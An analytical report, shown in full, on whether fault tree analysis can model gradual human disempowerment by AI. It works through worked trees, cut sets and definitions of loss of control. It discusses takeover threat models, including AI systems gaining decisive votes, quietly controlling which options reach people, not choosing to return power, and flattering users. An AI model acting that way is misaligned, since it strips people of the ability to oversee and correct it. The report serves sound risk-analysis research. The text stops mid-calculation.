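# Fault trees for gradual human disempowerment: can failure decomposition handle an end-state that is not an accident?

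## What is a fault tree, and what would it have to explain here?

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how a particular bad outcome could happen. The analyst writes the outcome at the top of a page, lists underneath it the causes that would be enough to produce it, and does the same for each cause until the causes are simple enough to need no further breakdown. The finished diagram is a fault tree. Engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s for missiles, aircraft, nuclear reactors and spacecraft. The outcome at the top is usually an accident, such as a launch nobody ordered, an explosion or a release of radioactive material.

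Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, and eventually for good, because AI systems take over the work that made those institutions depend on people. This could happen without any accident. It is far from obvious whether fault trees, which were made for analysing accidents, can break such an outcome down into causes, and the answer depends on details of both the method and the hypothesis.

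### From the top event down

The *top event* is the outcome at the head of the tree. *Basic events* are the causes at the bottom, which the analyst chooses not to break down further. Logic gates connect the levels. The output of an *OR gate* occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and that of an *AND gate* occurs only if all of them do.

The reasoning is deductive, in the sense that it works back from a supposed failure to its causes. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, tell the analyst to "think myopically". If no water comes out of a tap, the next line of the tree should give only the immediate causes, which are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The water company appears several steps later, if at all. Small steps make it harder to skip a cause that lies in between.

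A pumping system from the same handbook is small enough to work through by hand. Water flows from a single source, through two pumps side by side, then through one valve, to nozzles that drench a launch pad. Either pump can do the job alone, so the second is a backup. Ignoring the pipes, the top event "no water reaches the nozzles" occurs if the valve fails closed, OR if pump 1 fails AND pump 2 fails. Call the pump failures A and B and the valve failure C. In engineers' notation, where a plus sign means OR and a dot means AND, the whole tree is:

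T = C + A·B

A *cut set* is any combination of basic events that would cause the top event. A *minimal cut set* is one that would no longer be enough if any event were removed. "Valve and pump 1 both fail" is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the valve failure alone would cause the top event. This system has two minimal cut sets, {C} and {A, B}.

Real trees rarely start out so tidy. Another engineer might draw the same system as an AND gate over two branches, (A + B + C) and (C + A·B). Multiplying out gives A·C, A·B, B·C, A·B again, C, and A·B·C. Every other product that contains C is redundant, because C suffices by itself. Striking those and the repeated A·B leaves C + A·B, as before. Andrews and Lunt point out in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that different engineers will probably draw different trees for the same failure, but that the minimal cut sets will still agree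 as long as the logic does. A fault tree covers only the causes that its makers thought of and judged realistic, so if both engineers forget the valve, the algebra will not put it back.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the valve fails closed on 1 occasion in 1,000, that each pump fails on 1 occasion in 50, and that the failures are independent. The chance that both pumps fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Adding the valve's 0.001 gives 0.0014. This sum counts twice the occasions on which the valve and both pumps all fail, so the exact answer is 0.0014 − 0.0000004 = 0.0013996. Engineers usually skip that correction because, as Andrews and Lunt explain, a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets would need about five billion such corrections for the pairs alone.

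So the nozzles stay dry about 14 times in 10,000, and the valve accounts for ten of those. A third pump would reduce the figure to about 10 in 10,000, and a second valve alongside the first would reduce it to about 4. Engineers use fault trees largely to get results like this, and Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to the total. But multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If both run off one power cable, the cable is a *common cause*, a single condition that makes supposedly separate failures happen together, and 0.0004 is much too low an estimate of the chance that both pumps fail.

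The same tree also shows how to prevent the top event. If we replace each failure with its absence and swap the AND and OR gates, the equation becomes "no C, and either no A or no B". A *minimal path set* is a smallest set of basic events whose prevention guarantees that the top event does not occur. This tree has two, {A, C} and {B, C}, so the pad gets its water as long as the valve and at least one pump work.

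The two minimal cut sets have no member in common, so none of the three failures is a *necessary condition*, an event without which the top event cannot occur. If the analyst changes the top event to "fire destroys the pad", which takes a fire as well as a dry set of nozzles, the minimal cut sets become {fire, C} and {fire, A, B}. Fire is in both, so preventing it is a complete path set on its own. A necessary condition is therefore a very good place to intervene, but whether one exists can depend on how the analyst defines the top event.

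### Missiles, reactors and the event tree

Andrews and Lunt credit the idea of the fault tree to Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who was working on the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American intercontinental ballistic missile. Ericson (1999) adds a colleague, Mearns, and dates the idea to about 1961. Bell's safety study followed in September 1962, and Boeing took up the technique for the wider weapon system. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, required contractors to find the probability of an inadvertent launch. The plan's worked example defined such a launch as "at least silo cover removal and first stage ignition". Three branches led to this event: the launch sequence might start improperly; random failures might produce the launch events without the sequence; or the sequence might start partway through, with random failures supplying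 the skipped steps.

Boeing then applied the method to aircraft. Boeing reports in *Fault Tree for Safety* that the US Air Force rated Minuteman the safest missile of its kind in its inventory, though this is the company's account of its own work. NASA was slower to adopt the method. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA lost interest in quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

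The most ambitious early application was to nuclear power. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen proposed to combine fault trees, more powerful computers and the growing body of data on how plant components performed in operation. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). According to the commission's later history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team greatly improved the method but had too little data, and presented its very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the uncertainty justified. Critics challenged the calculations, and in 1977 the commission set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. His committee severely criticised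 the study but praised its methodology and recommended that the commission use it more widely. Stamatelatos and colleagues, however, date the nuclear industry's own use of such risk assessments to the years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

Rasmussen's team also used *event trees*, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and forks each time a safety system either works or fails, so that one beginning leads to many possible endings. Fault trees supply the odds at the forks, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains. If a fire breaks out on the launch pad once in 100 launches and the nozzles stay dry 14 times in 10,000, the path "fire, then no water" has a probability of 14 in a million per launch. (That assumes the fire does not damage the pumps. Each probability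 along a path has to take account of what has already happened on it.)

Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend working backward when an analyst knows the outcome and wants its causes, and forward when the analyst knows the cause and wants its outcomes. A full risk assessment generally needs both, because working forward can reveal outcomes that nobody had thought to put at the top of a tree. Gradual disempowerment seems to suit the backward method, because proponents of the idea describe the end-state at some length but name no initiating event. A looser way of working backward is the *pre-mortem*, in which people assume that a failure has already happened and write down how it came about.

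### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control these systems by voting, choosing what to buy, going on strike and boycotting companies. The other part is that the systems cannot run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and audiences, so they have to keep such people alive, reasonably capable and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence may well be the more important one, and that it is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

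The economy is one example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of that output for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, wages stop being households' main source of income, and businesses produce less for people as their spending power falls. This can happen without any employer wanting it, because a firm that insists on human staff and oversight loses ground to a firm that doesn't.

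States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. A government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot antagonise them too far, and they can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live more off oil revenue or similar income than off their citizens' taxes, as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens. Citizens take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the groups it needs. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would depend on its people even less than a rentier state does.

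The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on a large share of what circulates, that limit weakens, and ideas can spread because they suit those systems or because they exploit human weaknesses very efficiently.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to keep another in check only moves the burden. If the economy stopped paying people wages, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then live off the state, which used to live off them, and it would gain leverage over them just when it needed them least. Harm also spreads between the systems as readily as help does. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and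 win rules that let them automate more.

This could happen without AI systems conspiring or even wanting anything, because companies, governments and individuals follow incentives that already exist. On this account, people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its developer intended. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but have very little control, from the more severe *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in either case.

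The strength of this argument depends largely on whether people can keep deliberate control of institutions that no longer depend on them. Retired people do little paid work but still have considerable political weight in many democracies, which suggests that a vote can keep its force without a job behind it. But pensioners vote in states that still rely on their working children, so they don't show what would happen if states needed no human workers. Rentier states, which point the other way, are also an imperfect test because they still employ human soldiers and officials. People might also keep control through ownership, by holding shares in the AI economy and living off the returns. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But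 the aristocracy lost power to other people, so it is a weaker precedent than the argument needs. Each mechanism is plausible on its own, but their combined strength is unknown, and Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence would be critically compromised among the questions still to answer.

### An awkward thing to put at the head of a tree

An inadvertent launch happens at a particular time, and afterwards nobody disputes that it happened. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend analysing failure instead of success partly because failure is easier to agree on. People can argue about whether an aircraft that falls short of its specifications is a success, but not about whether it has crashed. Gradual disempowerment is more like the aircraft that falls short. It has no moment of failure, so it is hard to fit into a method whose top event must either occur or not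 occur. In its relative form, it might coincide with rapid growth, falling crime and a flourishing of human art, and many of the people living through it might deny that anything had gone wrong.

The system that is supposed to fail was also never designed. Boeing's rules for the Minuteman trees took as their baseline "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated". In the nuclear regulator's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) expect a system to have identifiable parts, a purpose and a boundary, though it need not be a machine, and one of their examples is a local school system. But an economy has no design to check against, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it serves human interests largely as a by-product of needing human labour. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI is behaving as companies normally do. Fault tree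 vocabulary has some room for this, since Stamatelatos and colleagues call it a fault, though not a failure, when a drawbridge opens correctly on a command that came at the wrong time. But that classification depends on knowing when the bridge should open, and the equivalent standard for an economy is less clear.

Finally, gradual disempowerment has no past cases. That need not rule out a fault tree, because Rasmussen's team was also studying an accident that had never happened. But the team had a record, if a thin one, of how valves, pumps and other parts behaved, and a fault tree can use the known failure rates of parts to estimate the unknown rate of the whole. Boeing told its contractors to extend each branch to the level at which they could readily substantiate a probability. It is hard to see where that level would be for "a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes". History offers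 partial analogies, such as oil states, but no failure rates, so a tree for gradual disempowerment would have to be useful for its cut sets and path sets, without a credible probability at the top.

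## Can a gradual loss of human influence serve as a top event?

Stamatelatos and colleagues call a binary outcome "intrinsic" to a fault tree. But human influence over an economy or a state can fall by a fifth or by half, or disappear from one ministry while remaining in another. An analyst therefore has to define what counts as losing that influence before drawing a fault tree for the loss.

A fault tree contains only causes of its top event, so a badly chosen top event spoils the rest of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a surprising number of studies went wrong at this step because the analyst felt sure of the definition and never checked it with the people who needed the answer.

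### What a top event has to specify

NASA's handbook recommends defining success first and deriving failure from it. Suppose a cooling system works if at least two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours. It fails if fewer than two do so. This definition specifies what fails, how much of it has to fail and over what period. The analyst also sets the system's boundary and records an assumed state for whatever lies just outside it, such as the power supply. The finished tree represents one configuration at one time, so a mission with several phases may need a separate top event for each.

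A matter of degree can serve as a top event, provided that someone picks a cut-off and can give a reason for it. Continuous quantities are awkward to model in a fault tree, and Stamatelatos and colleagues admit that a half-open valve is harder to model than a stuck one. But their handbook also gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the office at 8:30 and will tolerate 9:00. Heavy traffic, a flat tyre, a damaged car and a fatal crash are increasingly serious, and the driver's purposes determine where failure begins. The handbook suggests setting the "maximum tolerable failure" at an accident that damages the car and causes a long delay but injures nobody.

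"Humans lose influence" is a much less usable definition than "the driver is late", partly because it doesn't specify what fails. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control is not binary, and that people can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a city council might hand its traffic lights, bus timetables and road repairs to AI systems and still decide whether to allow cars in the centre.

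It is also unclear whose influence counts. Chin and colleagues point out that in the same situation one group may be in control while another has lost it. If a government automates its police and tax offices, the ministers may gain exactly the influence that the citizens lose, and an average would show no change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they say the scale is only for orientation and has no calibrated units or universal threshold. They also leave open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions people can still contest.

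The phrase gives no period either, though that is easy to fix. The system's boundary is harder to define. The analyst of a cooling system can assume that the mains supply works. If the system is the whole of human society, almost nothing lies outside it, and the people who would have to judge whether the event has occurred are part of it. Limiting the system to one country restores a boundary of sorts, but the analyst must then assume a state for the rest of the world. That assumption matters a lot, because a country whose rivals are automating their armies has much less freedom to keep people in its own.

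### A line on a scale

The most direct fix is to pick something measurable and set a threshold for it. The top event could be "labour's share of American output falls below 20 per cent and stays there for five years", which either happens or doesn't. But this event might have little to do with influence, which people might keep through votes or shares after losing their wages. They could also earn good wages for carrying out an AI system's instructions.

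RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests some quantities that come closer to measuring human influence: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI's authority covers. Even these are ambiguous. The override rate in a hospital could fall because doctors have given up challenging the system, or because the system has improved and they disagree with it less often. We can't tell from a low rate whether an override would succeed if the doctors wanted one, which is what matters here.

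Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment on a smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses many real conversations with AI assistants. In some, assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and the users appeared to follow them word for word. In others, users treated the assistant as an authority figure. The potential for disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback data, though the reasons are uncertain. The study focuses on individuals in particular situations because that form of disempowerment is feasible to investigate. Extending its findings to society would require a further argument, because a population could rely heavily on chatbots for marriage advice and still have a parliament that could ban them.

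A number can also give the false impression that something has been measured. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) translates published scenarios into quantities. For one in which AI systems seize control of energy supplies, it puts the lower bound of the economic impact at 5 per cent of electricity demand going unmet for three months, and the upper bound at 15 per cent. For another, about an AI email helper that leaves its users cynical, it assumes a rise of one percentage point in the rate of anxiety disorders among American adults. An engineer could use any of these clear thresholds as a top event, but they are based on assumptions. They also measure harm, so they would not detect a loss of influence among people who remained comfortable.

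### How ecologists bounded a slow collapse

Conservation biologists have faced a similar problem. The International Union for Conservation of Nature keeps a Red List of species at risk of extinction, which is defined fairly clearly as the death of the last individual. In 2008 the organisation began to develop a matching list for ecosystems, but an ecosystem rarely disappears the way a species does. For example, a lake may silt up and become a marsh where some of the old plants and animals still live.

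Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, note that risk assessment assumes a discrete endpoint, which ecosystems don't have. They define *ecosystem collapse* as a transition beyond a bounded threshold in one or more of the variables that define the ecosystem's identity. A bounded threshold is a range with an upper and a lower limit. The assessor describes the ecosystem's defining features, chooses variables that track them, records those variables' values in a healthy reference period, and then states the range within which collapse occurs.

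Their worked case is the Aral Sea in central Asia. From 1911 to 1960 the sea was roughly stable, with a volume of 1,089 cubic kilometres, 20 species of fish and a commercial catch of 44,000 tonnes a year. Then irrigation schemes took more and more water from the two rivers that feed it. Keith and colleagues assume that the ecosystem collapsed at some time between 1976 and 1989, when most of its characteristic life disappeared, and they take their thresholds from the data for those years. These put the collapse at a volume between 763 and 364 cubic kilometres, a loss of 30 to 67 per cent. By then there were only four to ten species of fish, and the catch was zero. The sea still held a great deal of water, but the ecosystem had collapsed on this definition because saline lakes and desert were replacing it.

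The range also means that an assessor has to state a probability as an interval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey of a similar lake leaves a 30 per cent chance that the volume is above the range, a 50 per cent chance that it is inside and a 20 per cent chance that it is below. The probability that the ecosystem still exists is then between 30 and 80 per cent. The interval is this wide because people disagree about what "collapse" means and because measurements of the water contain errors.

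An analyst could borrow this by giving the fault tree two top events, one at each edge of the range. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise an analyst who is unsure of the top event to write down alternatives and assess each. If "people have lost most of their influence" and "people have lost nearly all of it" have the same minimal cut sets, the vagueness doesn't affect the analysis. If a cause appears under only one of them, the definition matters for that cause.

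Keith and colleagues left ecosystem services, such as clean water or fish to eat, out of their definition because the value of these services varies from place to place and a change that promotes one service can harm wildlife. The loss of an ecosystem's characteristic species, however, is always a loss for conservation. By the same reasoning, a definition of disempowerment should probably cover only influence, not welfare, since AI could raise one while lowering the other.

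But the Aral Sea had fifty years of stable records before it began to decline, and the ecologists set the threshold after the collapse. They concede that this is the easiest kind of case. For an ecosystem that still exists, they suggest looking at places within its range where it has already collapsed. The equivalent for human influence might be an electronic trading floor or an online marketplace where software already makes nearly all the decisions. These samples are imperfect because people outside them can still shut them down.

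### Losing the way back

Another solution is to leave the level of influence vague and define the top event as the loss of any means of regaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues already wrote of an "effectively irreversible" loss. Sienicki and Sienicki are more explicit, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Their definition excludes dependence on AI, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control.

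The top event now sits above an AND gate, since it requires both that people have too little influence and that they cannot restore it. This makes the threshold for "too little" less important, because if people can take back control whenever they like, it matters less how much they exercise this year. It also means that preserving the means of restoration would be enough to prevent the top event, whatever happened to influence. That result is partly an artefact of the definition, just as fire became a necessary condition in the launch-pad example because the example was about fire. A society could spend a century under the direction of AI systems, able to take back control but never doing so, and the top event would not have occurred, even though some people would regard that century as the catastrophe.

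The analyst has to write irreversibility into the definition of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a fault that occurs from one that continues to exist, but say the difference matters only for calculating probabilities. The tree diagram therefore uses the same kind of box for a fault that engineers could repair in an hour and one that they could never repair.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why humans might not regain control. AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, and they might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And once AI systems were part of a great many decision-making structures, removing them would be very costly and complex. The last two are matters of degree. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which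 normal institutional processes can't rebuild lost human capacity because the investment would be too large for any institution to justify. Its position depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated and which parts of them have lost the skills. So the threshold moves, and crossing it means that recovery would cost too much, not that it would be impossible. If a country could rebuild a human civil service in thirty years, at enormous expense, it isn't obvious whether it has lost the ability to recover.

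Models can supply a more precise figure. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability and delegation to AI with two linked equations. These assume that learning requires both practice and existing capability, and that people forget skills they don't use. The model, calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold for the loss of capability. This threshold is only as reliable as the equations. Records of how fast pilots lose their manual flying skills can support the model's rate of decline, but they can't confirm a tipping point that no profession has yet passed.

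Permanence is a separate problem because nobody can observe it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same visible losses may be temporary in one society and permanent in another, depending on what possibilities remain, and that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. For example, Keith and colleagues say the collapse of the Aral Sea may or may not be reversible, since engineers may be able to restore the water in a small part of it but the Aral salmon is apparently extinct. An analyst who wants a testable event has to replace "never" with a period, such as "not within ten years by any means then available". That is workable, but it no longer covers all of the future, as the original worry did.

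### Counting coalitions

The third repair is to look for an end-state in the structure of decision-making. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. The basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group of decision-makers that can settle an outcome whatever the others want. A *minimal coalition* is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left.

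Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are human and how many are AI). They also identify three ways human agency erodes. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people hold decision-making roles. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes the composition of decisive coalitions. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Erosion ends in a *terminal state*, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux offer this state as a fixed point for measuring how much further a society could erode.

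A committee of five that decides by majority vote is small enough to check by hand. Any three members can carry a decision, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Now suppose that AI systems replace the human members one at a time. (Each swap is disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement at once.)

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
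|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three remaining people can still carry any decision if they agree. The third swap gives that power to the three AI members instead. So a process that looks smooth from outside, one seat at a time, contains the definite event that a fault tree needs. Of the three metrics, only composition shows this event, because the committee has ten minimal coalitions of three members in every row.

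The committee can be modeled directly as a fault tree. The top event is "people cannot carry a decision by themselves", and each basic event is "an AI system takes this seat". The top event occurs when any three of the five basic events do. (Fault tree software has a *combination gate* for this, so the analyst doesn't have to draw all ten combinations.) The minimal cut sets are the ten groups of three seats. The minimal path sets are the same ten groups, because keeping any three seats in human hands prevents the top event. Each minimal path set is therefore one of the committee's minimal coalitions, kept wholly human. The same holds under other voting rules, so a list of an institution's minimal coalitions is also a list of the ways to protect it.

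If the committee needs four votes out of five, people can no longer carry a decision by themselves once the second AI member joins, since only three of them are left. But two people can still block any decision, so people keep a veto until the fourth AI member joins. "Humans lose influence" now describes two different events, two swaps apart. In between, neither side can act without the other, which fits Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control without AI gaining it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect would depend on the kind of presence required. Requiring one person in every minimal coalition would preserve a human veto, but people could change things without AI's agreement only if at least one coalition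 were made up entirely of people.

Agenda control doesn't appear in the table. Suppose the committee has five human members and decides by majority, but an AI system screens the proposals and drops some before the members see them. People still fully control every decision that reaches a vote. To capture the problem, the analyst has to treat the screener as a sixth participant whose consent every proposal needs. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now has four participants including the screener, so none is all human. In the fault tree, "an AI system takes over the screening" becomes a minimal cut set on its own. This one change outside the voting has the same effect as three changes inside it, and the analyst will miss it if the system boundary includes only the committee.

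### Rule by AI, or rule by a few?

The terminal state alone, used as a top event, fits oddly with what people fear. Suppose one of the five human members seizes all the votes. There is now a single minimal coalition, decisive for every choice, and it has one human member. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which treats the same notion formally, calls the sole member of a one-member decisive coalition a dictator. Three generals who must all agree, and who need nobody else, also satisfy the condition. Few people would see a loss of human influence in a committee of five people that acts only by unanimous vote, but it meets the literal condition too, because its one minimal coalition is the whole committee.

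The condition also misses cases in the other direction. In the last row of the table, AI systems hold every seat, but there are still ten minimal coalitions, so the committee has not reached the terminal state. It would reach that state if the AI members always voted alike, for example because they were copies of one model. Three such copies on a five-member committee would form a single coalition that decided everything. The formal end-state would then depend on how far the AI systems agreed with one another, which is hardly the main concern for the people on the committee.

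The composition metric can separate rule by AI from rule by a few people, with a top event such as "A single minimal coalition, with no human member, is decisive for every choice." "No all-human coalition is decisive for any important choice" is probably the better top event, since it doesn't require the AI systems to act as one. But an analyst should hesitate before excluding human oligarchy, because for nearly everyone alive, losing all influence to a few people with obedient AI systems would be about as bad as losing it to the systems themselves. Covering both outcomes requires either a wider top event or two trees, and only the people who commission the analysis can say which outcome they want to prevent.

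Moving from a committee to a country raises a larger difficulty, because an economy has no list of members or voting rule. Even where a written rule exists, it may not describe who decides. Five human members who approve every AI recommendation without reading it would still be in the top row of the table, with ten all-human coalitions. One could argue that they have kept the power to refuse and are choosing not to use it, but that would be much less convincing after twenty years in which nobody had learned to evaluate a recommendation.

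### What each definition costs, and whether anyone would notice

A threshold on a measured quantity is the easiest definition to apply, but it is less relevant, because the public can know that the number has moved and still disagree about whether it ever measured influence. A point of no return captures what makes the prospect frightening, but observers could confirm it only by trying to go back and failing, when the knowledge would be of little use. The formal end-state is exact, but somebody has to reduce a society to members, choices and rules. That reduction is most reliable for bodies such as courts, central banks and company boards, whose rules are already written down.

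These definitions also differ in how easily a loss of influence could be observed. The membership of a formal body is easy to count, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and organisations track the human share of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change is likely to look catastrophic. Agenda control is much harder to detect because, as Boudreaux says in the RAND interview, people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had excluded. Apparent safeguards can also mislead. *Policy myopia* describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal channel for objections and then uses its existence to justify handing over more decisions. Anyone counting complaints procedures would mistake this for an improvement. Even in the narrower field of military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that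 people might not detect subtle decreases in control before they have ceded authority, though it expresses hope that methods like those used in time-series forecasting could eventually give earlier notice.

Organisations can test part of the recovery side directly. Moon and Boudreaux want them to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office could do this by running one department without its AI systems for a month. A successful drill would prove little about a whole country, but a failed one would be evidence of a problem while other departments still had people who knew the work. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

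This suggests a top event that combines elements of each approach: "At some time before 2060, no all-human coalition in this country can carry a decision on taxation, policing or the use of AI against the opposition of AI systems, and none could regain that power within ten years." This definition specifies what fails, whose power it is, the period and the boundary. The numbers and the list of subjects are open to dispute, so a careful analyst would vary them and see which cut sets remained. People would also recognise the event too late if they waited for all of it to happen. The Red List has the same problem and deals with it by attaching warnings to stages of decline. An ecosystem that has lost 30 per cent of its area in fifty years counts as vulnerable, one that has lost 50 per cent as endangered, and one that has lost 80 per cent as critically endangered. But unlike the ecologists who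 studied the Aral Sea, the statisticians, journalists and judges who would have to raise the alarm about human influence are inside the system they would be measuring, and many of them would be using AI to measure it.

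## What does a tree for human disempowerment look like, and what can be read off it?

Once an analyst has settled the period and the boundary, the top event can be stated briefly as "people can no longer restore effective influence over the economy, the state and culture." The illustrative tree below is original to this report and combines mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe with objections that critics have raised. A real analysis would need many more than its seven basic events, but a tree this small can be worked through by hand and is still enough to produce serious disagreement about what to do.

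### Building the tree

An AND gate directly beneath the top event joins a loss of influence and a failure to recover it. The analyst then breaks down the loss of influence by domain.

In the economy, the obvious basic event is E1, "AI makes human labour unnecessary", but people could still own the machines. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, critical notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to subsistence level, and if it doesn't, governments can tax them. So the economic branch needs a second event, E2, "ownership and spending no longer give people control", joined to E1 by an AND gate. E2 can happen without anyone losing money. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit points out that Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's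 Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say in the taxes and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has little control over either.

A state depends less on its people when it doesn't need their work, so E1 appears again in the state branch. Using the same event in both branches is a simplification, because a country could automate its factories and keep human soldiers. The other event in this branch is S2, "formal political checks fail" (E1 takes the place of S1). Elections and courts might still exist when S2 occurs. *Policy myopia* describes an end-state in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority, but power has moved to optimisation processes that are indifferent to human participation.

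For culture, the analyst might start with C1, "AI systems make most culture". Davidson argues that people with money would still dominate demand, whoever made the culture. Some would fall for content that exploited their weaknesses, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those doing well. The cultural branch therefore also needs C2, "people no longer select which culture spreads". Kulveit thinks C1 leads to C2 more easily than Davidson suggests, because culture forms consumers' preferences. His example is anonymous accounts that influence right-wing discussion in the United States but are run from India and Pakistan by people with hardly any money.

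Either of two events is enough to prevent recovery, so they go under an OR gate: R1, "people do not notice the loss in time", and R2, "people cannot coordinate to reverse it". Davidson is sceptical about both but tries to make the best case for them. For R1, customers might prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies might stop offering systems that give honest answers about where things are heading. For R2, two countries might both want a deal but fail to reach one because neither country's AI could verify that the other's would comply. Verification would require inspecting all of the other side's code and training data, and each country would fear that the inspector was passing on its secrets.

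The whole tree, with one gate still open, is:

- **Top event:** people can no longer restore effective influence (AND)
  - People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture (AND in version A, OR in version B)
    - Economy (AND): E1, AI makes human labour unnecessary; E2, ownership and spending no longer give people control
    - State (AND): E1 again; S2, formal political checks fail
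    - Culture (AND): C1, AI systems make most culture; C2, people no longer select which culture spreads
  - Recovery fails (OR): R1, people do not notice the loss in time; R2, people cannot coordinate to reverse it

### One gate, two answers

In version A, people lose their influence only if all three domains fail. As an equation, this is:

T = (E1·E2)·(E1·S2)·(C1·C2)·(R1 + R2)

E1 appears twice, but it is one event that needs to occur only once. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of over 150 papers on the method, gives the example of a computer whose single power supply appears at two places in the tree, with both copies shaded to show that they are the same power supply. Striking the repeated E1 leaves two minimal cut sets of six events each: {E1, E2, S2, C1, C2, R1} and {E1, E2, S2, C1, C2, R2}. The first five events are in both sets, so each is necessary,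 but neither R1 nor R2 is, because either one is enough when combined with those five.

In version B, the failure of any one domain is enough:

T = (E1·E2 + E1·S2 + C1·C2)·(R1 + R2)

Multiplying out gives six minimal cut sets of three events each: {E1, E2, R1}, {E1, E2, R2}, {E1, S2, R1}, {E1, S2, R2}, {C1, C2, R1} and {C1, C2, R2}. No event appears in all six, so no single event is necessary. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a cut set with too few elements may indicate a vulnerability, and the cut sets in version B are half the size of those in version A.

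To compare the two versions, suppose each basic event has probability 0.5 and all seven are independent. The 0.5 is a placeholder, not an estimate, and the independence assumption is almost certainly false. In version A, the probability that all five necessary events occur is 0.5⁵, or 0.03125. Recovery succeeds only if neither R1 nor R2 occurs, which has probability 0.25, so it fails with probability 0.75. The top event therefore has probability 0.03125 × 0.75, or about 0.023.

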